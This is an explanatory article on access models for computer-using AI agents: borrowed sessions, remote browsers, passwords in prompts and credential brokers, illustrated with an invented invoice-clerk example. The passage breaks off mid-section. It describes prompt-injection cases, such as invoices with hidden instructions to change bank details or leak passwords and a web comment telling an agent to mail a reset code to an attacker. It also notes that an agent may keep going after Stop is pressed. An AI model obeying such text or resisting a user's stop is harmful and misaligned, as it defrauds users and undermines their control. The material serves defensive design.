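# Identity, credentials and access for computer-using agents, and why to design them before building the agent

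## What is a computer-using agent, and what do identity, credentials and access mean for it?

A computer-using agent (also called a computer-use agent, or CUA) is an AI system that operates software through the interface people use. It receives a picture of the screen, or an outline of a web page, and responds with clicks and keystrokes. It can therefore fill in a form or move a record in a program that has no application programming interface (API), which is a set of commands that one program offers to another. Ping Identity, a company that sells login and access software, lists such agents in its documentation, *Computer-Using Agents (CUAs)* (2025), as best suited to "legacy, desktop, or closed-source applications without APIs".

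Much of the software that people want an agent to operate requires a login, and the login usually belongs to a person. Identity here means the person, organisation or program that a system records as responsible for an action. A credential is anything that proves a right to enter, such as a password or a key, and access is what the holder may do once inside. An agent's access model is the set of decisions about whose identity the agent uses, which credentials it holds, what it may do, for how long, and who can see and stop it.

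### The screen-and-action loop

The agent has two parts, a model that chooses actions and an ordinary program that carries them out. In the setup OpenAI documents for developers, the program sends the model a task in plain words and the model returns a list of actions. The program performs them in a browser or on a desktop, then sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model stops returning actions. In one example from the guide, the task includes typing "penguin" into a search box, and the model returns a left click at a point 405 pixels across and 157 pixels down, followed by the text to type.

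A computer-using agent has a short list of possible actions: click, double-click, drag, move, scroll, press a key, type, wait and take a screenshot. The list has no separate actions for paying, deleting or sending. A left click may select a search field on one page and approve a payment on another, so you cannot tell an action's effect (the lasting change or disclosure it causes) from the action alone.

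Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, describes the same cycle, which it calls the "agent loop", with 17 tools. The model can return several actions in one batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. A batch can complete a multistep operation in one turn, so Anthropic tells developers who want a person to confirm important actions to run that check before each action in the batch.

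Besides screenshots, the program can send the model a page's accessibility tree if it uses Anthropic's *Browser use tool*. The tree is a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields, with a reference for each element. The model can then ask for a click on "ref_4", for example, and the program looks up that reference and finds the Search button. References still work after layout changes that would make coordinates wrong. They don't work when the page draws its contents as an image, as a remote-desktop window does, so the model uses coordinates there.

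OpenAI now recommends another variant for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the model writes short scripts that control the mouse or the browser. One script can contain many actions, with loops and conditions. But the scripts still use the interface built for people, and the same login.

In each of these arrangements, the browser, rather than the model, connects to the website and stays logged in. According to OpenAI's guide, the browser's state is separate from the conversation with the model, and resuming the conversation does not restore a login. An agent's access therefore depends heavily on which browser its developer connects it to and which machine that browser runs on.

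An agent that calls a programming interface instead sends named commands, such as "create event", from a list the service publishes in advance. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. An agent on a programming interface is predictable and efficient but can do only what its predefined tools support. An agent on the screen can operate any graphical application, including old ones, but must call the model for each action. Working through the screen also means losing some access control, and explaining what is lost requires a few terms.

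### The vocabulary of identity and access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting access. Typing a password and a code from a phone to open webmail is authentication. A shared calendar applies an authorisation when it lets a colleague see appointments but not move them. The entity that receives authorisations is the principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder also call "the unit of accountability". In a shared document, the principal is the name that appears beside an edit in the version history. A principal need not be one person. If two people share an account, the system has one principal and cannot tell them apart.

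The web's basic protocol treats each request largely on its own, so websites need a way to remember that authentication has taken place. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011) sets out the standard for cookies, small pieces of data that a server stores in the browser and gets back with later requests. A session cookie marks the browser as logged in, which is why webmail can open the next morning without a password. The browser attaches the cookie automatically, whether a person or a program moved the mouse. Barth lists "ambient authority" among the standard's security considerations. The authority is ambient in that it comes with the request without anybody choosing to use it.

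A bearer token does a similar job between programs. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines it as a token that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. When a photo-printing service fetches pictures from a customer's online album, it may present such a token, and a thief who copied the token could fetch the same pictures. Tokens can be short-lived (the sample in the standard lasts 3,600 seconds), and they can carry a scope, a named limit on what the token can be used for, such as "View your calendar" on the screen where a person connects a new app.

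An agent that works through the screen is not bound by the limits a token's scope would set. Suppose a program holds a token for viewing a calendar and asks to delete an event. Under the standard, the server should refuse, and it can return a specific error, "insufficient_scope". If an agent instead clicks "Delete" on the calendar's web page, the request carries the owner's session cookie. The server deletes the event because the owner is allowed to delete events. Nothing in the request shows that the owner intended a narrower task.

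A programming interface makes narrow permission possible, but someone still has to define that permission and ask for it. Jones and Hardt leave the choice of scopes to each service, so a service that offers only "full access" gives a program at least as much unneeded authority as a login would. *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*, Kalyanasundaram's 2026 position paper from the software company WSO2, cites an industry report which found that the overwhelming majority of accounts and keys belonging to software carry more privilege than they need.

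The last term is the audit log, a record of who did what and when. The "recent activity" page of an email account is a small example. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a forerunner that records the date and time each file was last used. They note that it may help to discover misuse if nobody can tamper with it and the owner gets to see it. For agents, Kalyanasundaram wants the log to show who or what acted, on whose behalf, when, and on which resource. If a person and an agent share an account, a log that names only the principal doesn't show which of them acted. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* that in many systems, the services an agent acts on cannot reliably distinguish its actions from the user's.

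### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much an agent should be allowed to do comes from the same 1975 paper. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". At an airline, for example, a reservation agent may make and cancel bookings, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline withholds the list from reservation staff so that a request for it, such as one from the police, goes to the right level of management.

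The main reason they give for the principle is that it limits the damage from an accident or error, which matters even when there is no attacker. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

The wording covers programs as well as users, which matters most for computer-using agents because a program may need far less access than the person who starts it. Gong and colleagues observe that agents hold permissions comparable to their users' and class this as a violation of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They considered a violation a symptom of possible trouble, which the designer should either account for or show to be unimportant.

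### The confused deputy

Too much privilege becomes more dangerous when someone else can influence how a program uses it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory called SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, which also held the billing records.

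A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, found it valid for SYSX, and let the compiler overwrite the file, so the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers ways the compiler could have checked the file name, but none of them works well. Users had good reasons to send output to other directories, and someone might have a right to put a file in SYSX. A list of forbidden names would need revising whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff added the licence.

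Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". It had the user's authority for the debugging output and the company's authority for the statistics, but no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without the right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

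A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into misusing authority that another party gave it. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in a page, message or file and that an AI model wrongly follows as an instruction. A computer-using agent is a likely confused deputy because it reads text from outsiders while holding a login from its user.

The agent is arguably worse placed than the compiler. The user at Tymshare could choose only where the output went, whereas injected text may change what the agent does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C called language models "inherently confusable". The post compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent that attack because a database can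 keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and has no built-in way to separate the user's instructions from a stranger's. David C concludes that the flaw may never be completely fixed, and that designers should focus on firm limits outside the model.

Current documentation supports the caution, if not the prediction. Anthropic has trained its models to resist prompt injection and runs classifiers on the screenshots the models receive, but its guide still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

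### An invoice agent

In an invented example, an accounts clerk wants an agent to read supplier invoices in one mail folder and enter them as drafts in a web accounting application. The application has no programming interface, so the agent has to use its web pages. The clerk's computer is also logged in to the company's bank portal.

The easiest way to start is to let the agent use the browser that is already open. This is a borrowed session, a login that a person opened and an agent then uses. The agent can do everything the person may do in that session. The clerk authenticated earlier by logging in, and is the principal in the mail service, the accounting application and the bank portal. The job only requires reading one folder and saving drafts. It doesn't involve the bank portal, but a stray click could land there as easily as a malicious one. The suppliers, who write the invoices,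 are in roughly the same position as the user at Tymshare, because they supply text to a program that holds someone else's authority.

Kalyanasundaram reduces the problem for any system that receives an agent's request to one question: "who is acting, on whose authority, and within what limits?" For the clerk's agent, it helps to split this into separate questions and add others about time, oversight and stopping. On stopping, Saltzer and Schroeder point out that withdrawing access in the middle of a job may severely disrupt the work, while letting the job finish may be unacceptable if the data is sensitive. Stopping the clerk's agent partway through an invoice draft would do little harm, but stopping it partway through a change to a supplier's record might do more.

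An access model has to answer six questions. A borrowed session answers them too, by default:

| Question | Answer if the agent works in the clerk's browser |
|---|---|
| Who acts? | The clerk, as far as the three services can tell |
| With what proof? | The session cookies from the clerk's own logins |
| On what? | Anything the clerk may open or change in those sessions |
| For how long? | Until each session expires or the clerk logs out |
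| Seen by whom? | Whoever reads the services' logs, where the entries carry the clerk's name |
| Stopped how? | Someone halts the agent's program, or ends the session and logs the clerk out as well |

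## How does an agent come to hold a login?

The easiest way for a computer-using agent to get past a login page is to borrow a session the user already has open. The user can also log in to a separate browser and hand it over, or tell the agent the password. A fourth option is a credential broker, a service that enters or attaches a secret on the agent's behalf without exposing it to the model.

In all four arrangements, it helps to distinguish the secret from the session. The secret is the password, plus a one-time code if the site requires one. Once the site accepts the secret, a session cookie keeps the agent logged in. The password and the cookie can be stored on different machines, and the cookie can keep working long after the password was last used.

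### The agent works in the user's own browser or desktop

Chrome's auto browse, which Google announced in January 2026, is a typical case. The clicks and typing happen on the user's device (9to5Google, 2026), while the model that chooses them runs in the cloud. The agent can access the same sites as the user, including those where the user is already signed in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. OpenAI offers much the same thing. Its *Using your computer and browser* describes one plugin that works in the user's regular Chrome and another that operates desktop applications.

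Nobody hands over a secret here. The password stays wherever the user keeps it, and the cookie stays in the browser's profile on the user's disk. A screenshot of a page doesn't contain the cookie, so the model normally can't read it, and doesn't need to. (An agent that can also run commands on the machine might get at the browser's files, which is a good reason not to combine the two abilities.)

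The model can read whatever the pages show. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns users of the browser extension that anything visible in a tab where Claude is working ends up in the screenshots and becomes part of the conversation. For the accounts clerk, that includes any message on screen beside the invoice, and the company's bank balance if the agent opens the portal.

The second factor is rarely an obstacle, because the user passed it before the agent started. If a site prompts for it again, the person at the keyboard can respond. The site's log shows the clerk's account, on the clerk's usual computer, at the usual network address. Chrome's browsing history is more informative, because an icon marks the sites that Gemini visited. But that history is in the clerk's browser, so the administrator of the accounting application never gets it.

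Stopping the agent does not end the session, which the user is still using. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel may not even stop the agent if it is Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can use auto browse as one of its tools. Spark may look for another way to continue, possibly in a remote browser. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press Stop in Spark's own text box. A separate Chrome setting, "Let Gemini browse for you", turns the browsing ability off.

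Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts such as banking or healthcare. Each profile has its own cookies, so the clerk could create one and use it to log in to the mail service and the accounting application, but not the bank portal. The agent could still do everything the clerk is allowed to do in those two services.

OpenAI once offered a stricter option, the logged-out mode in its Atlas browser. OpenAI said that in this mode the agent used no pre-existing cookies and entered no account without the user's specific approval. OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026. The closest option now is the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, which keeps its own state and so starts without the user's Chrome sessions. The user can still log in there, however, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* notes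 that ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome when a signed-in session is available. A user who wants the agent to stay logged out has to decline that suggestion.

### The user logs in to a remote browser and hands it back

A remote browser runs on a computer that the agent's provider operates. It starts with none of the user's sessions, so somebody has to log in.

In the earlier version of this arrangement, described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login page and asked the user to take over the virtual browser. ChatGPT captured no screenshots while the user typed. The user then returned control, and the agent continued in the logged-in session. Cookies persisted between sessions.

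OpenAI has since withdrawn that product in favour of ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser was much stricter at first. According to the launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it accepted no credentials, worked only on public pages, and stopped a task if a site required a login. OpenAI soon relaxed this rule, announcing logins for Plus and Pro subscribers in the August 25, 2026 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes*.

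The new procedure replaces the takeover with a form. When the agent reaches a login page, a second model checks where the credentials would go and looks for signs of phishing, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*. The agent waits while the user enters the username, the password and, if the site requires one, a security code. The form sends these directly to the remote browser, which submits them and receives the cookie. OpenAI states that the model never sees the username or password and that the company does not store them.

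OpenAI tells users that the session may remain signed in for future tasks. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie on OpenAI's machine is then enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. The second factor therefore confirms that the right person was present at the login, but it doesn't confirm anything about a task the agent runs the following week.

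The site again records the user's account, but the login will probably appear to come from a new device with an IP address in a data centre. Some services alert the account's owner when this happens. An administrator reading the log might also notice, though a clerk on a business trip or a thief could produce the same entry.

Closing the laptop doesn't sign the agent out, because the cloud browser keeps running. To sign it out, the user deletes the browser data, for one site or for all of them, in ChatGPT's cloud browser settings. A website's ordinary log-out button ends the session only in the browser where the user presses it, but a service that offers "sign out of all devices" should be able to end the remote session as well. Notebookcheck's claim that users can't sign the agent out from the website therefore seems too strong.

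Google's remote browser stops at a login until the user takes over and completes it. Spark may start a task in the user's local Chrome, which has all of the user's sessions, and move it to the remote browser if the user's computer shuts down before the task finishes. The remote browser is separate, so the user may still have to log in there.

### The user gives the agent a password

This is the simplest arrangement to build. In its developer guide to computer use, Anthropic tells developers whose agent needs to log in to put the username and password in the prompt, inside tags that label them as credentials. Anthropic also warns in the guide that using applications that require a login increases the risk from prompt injection, and advises developers to avoid giving the model sensitive data, such as account login information. The two pieces of advice are easier to reconcile if the account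 is a minor one made for testing. The suggested tag, "robot_credentials", fits such an account better than it fits the clerk's.

Anthropic's sample program sends the whole conversation to the model in every round, with a default limit of ten rounds, so a password in the prompt can leave the developer's machine ten times in one task. The password also appears in the typing action that the model returns and in any log the developer keeps of the conversation. The cookie, by contrast, stays in the browser that the developer's program controls.

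The model has to read the password to type it, which exposes the password to prompt injection. If a supplier's invoice contains an instruction to copy the login details into a reply, and the model follows it, the supplier can log in from anywhere at any time. If the clerk has used the same password elsewhere, the supplier can also get into those accounts, including ones the agent never opened.

When a login has a second factor, the agent also needs the code. A person can pass on each code, but they have to be available when it arrives. Alternatively, the agent can fetch the code from the user's email. The clerk's agent already has access to the mailbox, so if the accounting application sent its codes there, the agent would hold both factors and the second would add very little protection. OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent gives a related example in which a malicious comment on a website instructs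 the agent to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to an attacker's site.

The accounting application records a login by the clerk from whichever machine runs the browser. Logging out ends that session, but anyone who has the password can open another. The access ends only when the clerk changes the password and the service cancels any open sessions.

Most consumer products discourage people from giving an agent their credentials directly. OpenAI tells users of its desktop app to enter credentials "only in the browser, never in the chat". Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from entering any sensitive data, and refers users to a credential broker if they want Claude to sign in for them.

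### A credential broker fills in the login

The broker in question is 1Password, a password manager. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* describes the integration as a beta for paying users of its macOS app, and it is off by default for organisations. 1Password has published how it works:

1. The 1Password app checks the code signature of the Claude app, which identifies the publisher of a program, and the user confirms the pairing. This happens once for each account.
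2. When Claude starts a new agent session, 1Password issues cryptographic keys that work for that session only.
3. At a login page, Claude requests a login for the site and can attach a reason. 1Password uses the request to find matching items but treats every part of it as an unverified claim.
4. The user sees which item Claude is asking for and can approve it, choose a different one or refuse. A fingerprint or similar check confirms the choice.
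5. The 1Password app sends the item in encrypted form to its own browser extension. Claude stops reading the page while the extension fills in the fields, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it failed, the extension clears the fields.
6. Claude learns only whether the login succeeded, and continues.

Claude can see a 1Password item's title, its username or email address, and the websites saved with it. The password stays in the vault, with a temporary encrypted copy in the extension's memory. The extension fills in an item only on a page that matches a saved website, so it won't fill in the login on a convincing imitation at another address, a protection people don't have when they type passwords by hand.

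While Claude controls a tab, the 1Password extension also removes its suggestions and pop-ups from the page. Otherwise Claude could click the "fill in my login" suggestion meant for the user and bypass the approval.

1Password can also fill one-time codes, so the agent gets past that kind of second factor without reading the code. This is convenient, but it puts both factors in one store. The user's approval remains separate, but it is a useful check only if the user reads the prompt. Injected text could lead Claude to request a login unrelated to the task and give a plausible reason. The vault wouldn't release the login without approval, but a clerk who has approved a dozen prompts that morning might approve this one too.

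1Password acknowledges that the secret could still leak in several ways. Malicious software running under the user's account could interfere with the process. The password is also briefly in the web page, where any of the page's scripts can read it, just as they can when a person types it.

With the user's permission, Google Password Manager signs Gemini in to a site, and Google states that the manager doesn't share the password with Gemini. The site then stays on a list headed "Gemini can sign in for you" until the user deletes it. The clerk would give permission for the accounting application once, whereas 1Password would ask again in each new agent session.

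Neither product suits an agent that runs at night with nobody there to approve anything. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, covers that case with stored credentials. Its computer-use feature became generally available on May 13, 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Computer-Use Agents Hit GA* (2026). Microsoft's documentation says that the person who builds the agent, called the maker, enters a username, a password and the web domain or desktop application where they belong. Microsoft's platform encrypts and stores the password. Alternatively, the organisation keeps the password in Azure Key Vault, a separate service for secrets, and the maker enters only the secret's name. When a matching login prompt appears during a run, the software fills in the credentials.

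Microsoft gives the example of an agent that logs in to a vendor's web portal every night and then updates a desktop business application. Microsoft says the model never has access to the credentials, and that several agents can reuse them. Sharing them saves work, but changing one password then affects every agent that relies on it, and a log entry for the account could come from any of those agents.

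The settings that Microsoft lists for a stored credential don't include a field for a one-time code. An unattended agent would therefore need an account that can log in without one, or some other way to supply it. This creates an awkward incentive to switch off the account's second factor, because that is the easiest way to make a nightly run dependable.

Copilot Studio has another setting that people could confuse with the stored logins. It determines whose credentials the agent uses to sign in to the Windows computer where it works, and the default is the maker's. Microsoft warns that if the maker shares an agent set up this way, anyone who uses it can act with the maker's access on that computer. If the clerk built the invoice agent and shared it with a colleague, the colleague could use the clerk's access through the agent.

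Of the four arrangements, brokers keep the best records. 1Password adds each grant to the item's usage history. Microsoft's run logs include screenshots, the coordinates and time of every click, and which credentials the agent used, and an organisation can keep them for anything from seven days to indefinitely. These records are all on the agent's side, and the visited site still records an ordinary login by the account's owner. A broker works the same way when a company creates an account for the agent itself.

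| | Own browser | Remote browser | Password in prompt | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where is the secret?** | With the user | Passes through a form to the provider's machine | In the conversation and its logs | In a vault |
| **Where is the cookie?** | User's browser | Provider's machine | Browser the program controls | Browser the broker fills |
| **Can the model read the secret?** | No, unless a page shows it | No, according to the provider | Yes | No, if the broker works as described |
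| **Can it read the cookie?** | Not from screenshots | Not from screenshots | Not from screenshots | Not from screenshots |
| **How does it pass a second factor?** | User passed it earlier | User types the code | Somebody supplies the code, or the agent fetches it | 1Password fills the code; Microsoft lists no field for one |
| **What does the site record?** | User, usual device | User, probably a new device | User, on the agent's machine | Account owner, on the machine with the browser |
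| **What ends the access?** | Logout or expiry | Clearing the remote data, logout or expiry | New password and cancelled sessions | Logout or expiry; withdrawing approval only prevents new logins |

### Local and remote execution

A broker can fill a login on the user's machine or on a remote one. 1Password also works with Browserbase, a service that runs browsers for AI agents. 1P_Blake explains in *Securing AI-driven browser workflows with Browserbase and 1Password* that a person also authorises the login there before the extension fills it in. But the choice of machine changes who could get at the credentials and who is around to notice if someone does.

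In *Delegated authority, running locally*, an article for 1Password, Culea (2026) explains that on an ordinary laptop, programs running under the same user account can read the tokens and keys that another program holds in memory. The laptop also has no built-in way to prove to an outside service which program is asking for access. The 1Password app partly makes up for this by checking the Claude app's code signature, which Culea calls a strong signal but not hardware-backed proof. The laptop does, however, have a person in front of it who can approve or refuse a login.

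Cloud machines have the opposite strengths. The platform can identify the program it is running and vouch for it. The user's saved passwords and other sessions aren't on the machine, so the agent has only the logins that the user chose to open there. But nobody is watching, and the agent keeps working for as long as the machine runs. *Agent identity architectures* (Li, 2026), also written for 1Password, argues that this tempts organisations to give remote agents broad and persistent permissions when they should issue narrow ones for each task. 1Password has a commercial interest in both articles because it sells products for this problem, but the reasoning doesn't depend on buying them.

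For the clerk's agent, a remote browser logged in to only the mailbox and the accounting application would be safer than the clerk's everyday browser in that the agent couldn't reach the bank portal. But those two sessions could stay open on someone else's computer over the weekend.

### How sessions last and end

When an agent logs in through a broker, its access can outlast the user's approval. 1Password destroys its temporary copy of the credentials when the agent signals that the task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at most. Anthropic therefore tells users that access ends when the task does, but this is true only of access to the password. The website's login cookie lasts for as long as the website allows, regardless of the nine-hour limit.

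Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser, so the cookie from a brokered login is stored there. Suppose the clerk approves a login to the accounting application on Monday morning and nobody logs out. When the agent starts a new task that afternoon, it is still logged in to the application and works in a borrowed session. It doesn't need to ask 1Password for anything, so the clerk gets no prompt.

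Logging out normally cancels the session on the server, while deleting a cookie removes only the browser's copy. The server may go on accepting any other copy until the session expires or the server cancels it. For much the same reason, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* warns people moving to a new browser not to share cookie or session files with anyone. Changing the password cancels other open sessions on only some services, so it's worth checking.

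To be sure that the agent no longer had access, the clerk would first stop it, so that it couldn't log in again. The clerk would then sign out of all devices in both services, delete any data in a remote browser, and revoke any standing permission in a password manager. The clerk would need a new password only if the old one had been in a prompt, or if there was some other reason to think it had leaked.

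Session length matters even if nobody steals a cookie. Li observes that a prompt injection that succeeds partway through a session gains whatever access the agent has at that moment. If the agent is logged in to the accounting application for ten minutes a day, a malicious invoice can do harm there only during those ten minutes. With a session that never closes, the invoice can do harm whenever the agent reads it.

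### Why hiding the password does not narrow the permissions

Suppose a supplier sends an invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to change the supplier's bank details in the accounting application, and the model follows them. The application saves the change as if the clerk had made it, whether the clerk put the password in the prompt or a broker filled it in. The broker doesn't prevent this because it has already filled in the password by the time the agent reads the invoice.

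If the hidden text asks for the clerk's password instead, the first agent may reveal it, but the second can't because it doesn't have it. This protection against theft is the real benefit of a broker, and it's considerable because someone can use a stolen password to do damage for months, in places far from the original task. But it doesn't prevent misuse of a login that nobody stole, such as changing the bank details.

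1Password lists the agent's ability to act inside the signed-in session among the risks it accepts, and says that its guarantees do not extend to "the agent's behavior once a session exists". Culea makes the same point about a more ambitious design, in which no token ever reaches the model. A prompt injection could not steal the token, but it could still steer the model into misusing the access the user had granted.

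Hiding the password from an agent does block some sensitive actions, such as changing the account's email address, but only on sites that ask for the password again first. The agent gets stuck there unless the broker fills in the password a second time.

A broker can also limit which accounts the agent enters. The clerk could approve the login for the accounting application and refuse one for the bank. Refusing has little effect in the clerk's everyday browser, because the bank portal is already open there. It has much more effect in a fresh profile or a remote browser, though the clerk can still only approve or refuse access to a whole account.

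A payment approval can be narrower than a login approval. The November 13, 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, describes ChatGPT Wallet, which lets an OpenAI agent pay for things. Before each payment, the user reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan. Wallet then supplies a substitute payment credential, so that neither the agent nor the merchant gets the real card number. Wallet hides the secret as a login broker does, but it also asks the user to approve one particular purchase at one particular price. When the clerk approves a login to the accounting application, the prompt names the account but has no way to limit the approval to saving drafts.

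## Why is a person's login too broad for one task?

The clerk's login to the accounting application lets the agent save drafts, but it also lets the agent do everything else the clerk may do there. The agent's excess authority is the set of effects that the login permits but the task does not need. If P is the set of permitted effects and N is the set of needed effects, excess authority is P \ N.

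### Counting the surplus

Suppose the clerk's open sessions allow 40 actions, and copying invoices needs five of them. In the mailbox, the agent has to read messages in the invoice folder and download attachments. In the accounting application, it has to search suppliers, view purchase orders and create a draft invoice.

| Service | Effects the login permits | Effects the task needs | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
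| Mail | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| Accounting | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Bank | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **40** | **5** | **35** |

The amount of excess access you count depends on how finely you divide what the login allows. Reading one folder and reading the whole mailbox are the same operation on different things. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore counts pairs of an operation and the resource it applies to. Its example is a coding assistant on GitHub, where programmers keep software projects in repositories. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. The token also covers every repository the user can access. For a user with 50 repositories, that makes roughly 2,000 pairs, of which the task needs two.

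A login can also permit too little. *Visual Authority Drift* (2026) sorts an agent's authorisation choices into minimum, broad and deny, and also counts denying necessary access as a failure of least privilege. If a task involves several groups of permissions, the agent has to get each group right, so tightly limiting access to the mailbox doesn't make up for allowing broad access to the bank portal.

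There also isn't always a single correct N. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their programming interfaces. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's mail, files and other services, had several smallest sets of permissions that authorised different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. The clerk's agent might identify a supplier from the supplier list or from past invoices. Either permission would do, so somebody has to decide which one could cause less harm.

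### Weighing the surplus by harm

Blocking the agent's access to the bank would reduce the surplus from 35 effects to 25. Removing the ten surplus effects in the mailbox would also reduce it to 25, but the agent could still make a bank transfer. One transfer could do more damage than thousands of changed mail labels, so the count means little unless each effect is weighted by the harm it could cause.

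Simple weights don't solve this. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, gives each permission one, two or three points according to its risk, so three trivial permissions weigh as much as one of the most dangerous. Parkinson and colleagues suggest one point for reading, three for writing and nine for administration. Changing a label and transferring money would each get three points, because both are forms of writing. Parkinson and colleagues intend their scores for ranking an agent's options and say the scores don't estimate loss. Microsoft's own scale is also coarse. *Incomparable Minima* found that it puts a permission reaching 355 endpoints (the addresses where an interface accepts requests) on the same level as one reaching 11.

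Adding up weights also misses dangerous combinations. Parkinson and colleagues would not let an agent combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The clerk's sessions include all three: invoices from outsiders, the company's bank balance and outgoing mail. In practice, a list of the worst effects and combinations is more useful than a total.

### Screens carry no scopes

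A service can define scopes for its programming interface because each command, unlike a click, has a fixed meaning. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical rule that allows an agent to click only at the point (246, 1023). The rule would be useless because another page, or the same page at a different screen resolution, may have a different button there.

The blog post *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* describes a user who wants an agent to draft an email but never send it. With a programming interface, the user could withhold the command for sending. On the screen, the Send button appears with the draft, and the user has to rely on the model not to click it. The clerk has the same problem if the accounting application puts "Save draft" next to "Submit".

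Some screens offer a choice of permissions, such as the page for connecting a new app, but agents don't reliably choose the narrow option. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that phone agents granted too much in ordinary permission pop-ups, even when nobody was trying to trick them, although the models differed considerably. *Visual Authority Drift* attributes some of these errors to how the screen presents the options. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents picked a tool with more privilege than necessary over 30% of the time. An agent that starts with a broad login may therefore widen its access further.

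### Roles fit jobs rather than tasks

Business applications divide permissions among users, usually by role. An accounts clerk's role has to cover whatever the job may involve over a year, such as correcting supplier records, cancelling duplicate invoices and preparing payments. Noyan describes this as a compromise companies made for people because setting permissions for each task was infeasible.

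Noyan's experiment gives a rough idea of how much unneeded access that compromise leaves. It uses 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Weighted by risk, the 15 permissions total 31 points. On the 100 tasks reserved for testing, limiting an agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of those points. Limiting it further to the permissions a small model predicted the task would need raised the reduction to 84.4%.

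The second figure makes the result look somewhat better than it is, because it also counts permissions that the system removed by mistake. With both limits in place, 23% of the tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The company is also synthetic, and its departments may be more neatly organized than real ones. Even so, most of the permissions that remained after the role limit were not needed for the task.

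Organisations often give people more access than their roles require. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), attributes this to old technology, poor implementation and permissions that pile up over time. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that today's access systems were designed for people, who have stable roles and fairly predictable habits.

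### One browser holds many logins

A role covers one application, but a browser can be logged in to dozens. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) treats all those logins as a single session. All ten surplus effects at the bank arise because the clerk had logged in there for some other reason.

The agent may also be able to reach accounts beyond the open sessions. *Mind the Web* (2025) notes that an agent in a browser extension can't read saved passwords, but can use the browser's autofill to log in to more websites. In that case, P should also include the accounts the browser could log in to.

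The logins may be far more powerful than a clerk's. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) gives the example of an agent with simultaneous access to email, source code and the consoles that control a company's cloud computers. Borah works for a company that sells security for AI agents, but it's easy to check this point by looking at a developer's open tabs.

### Browser rules assume that a person carries data between sites

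Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. A script from one origin can't read pages from another, so a script on a supplier's website can't read the bank portal in the next tab. The clerk can still copy a number from the portal into the supplier's form, because the policy doesn't restrict what a person decides to copy.

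Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that an agent can move data in the same way without anyone deciding to transfer it. Information the agent reads on one site stays in its interaction history, and the agent can later type it into another site.

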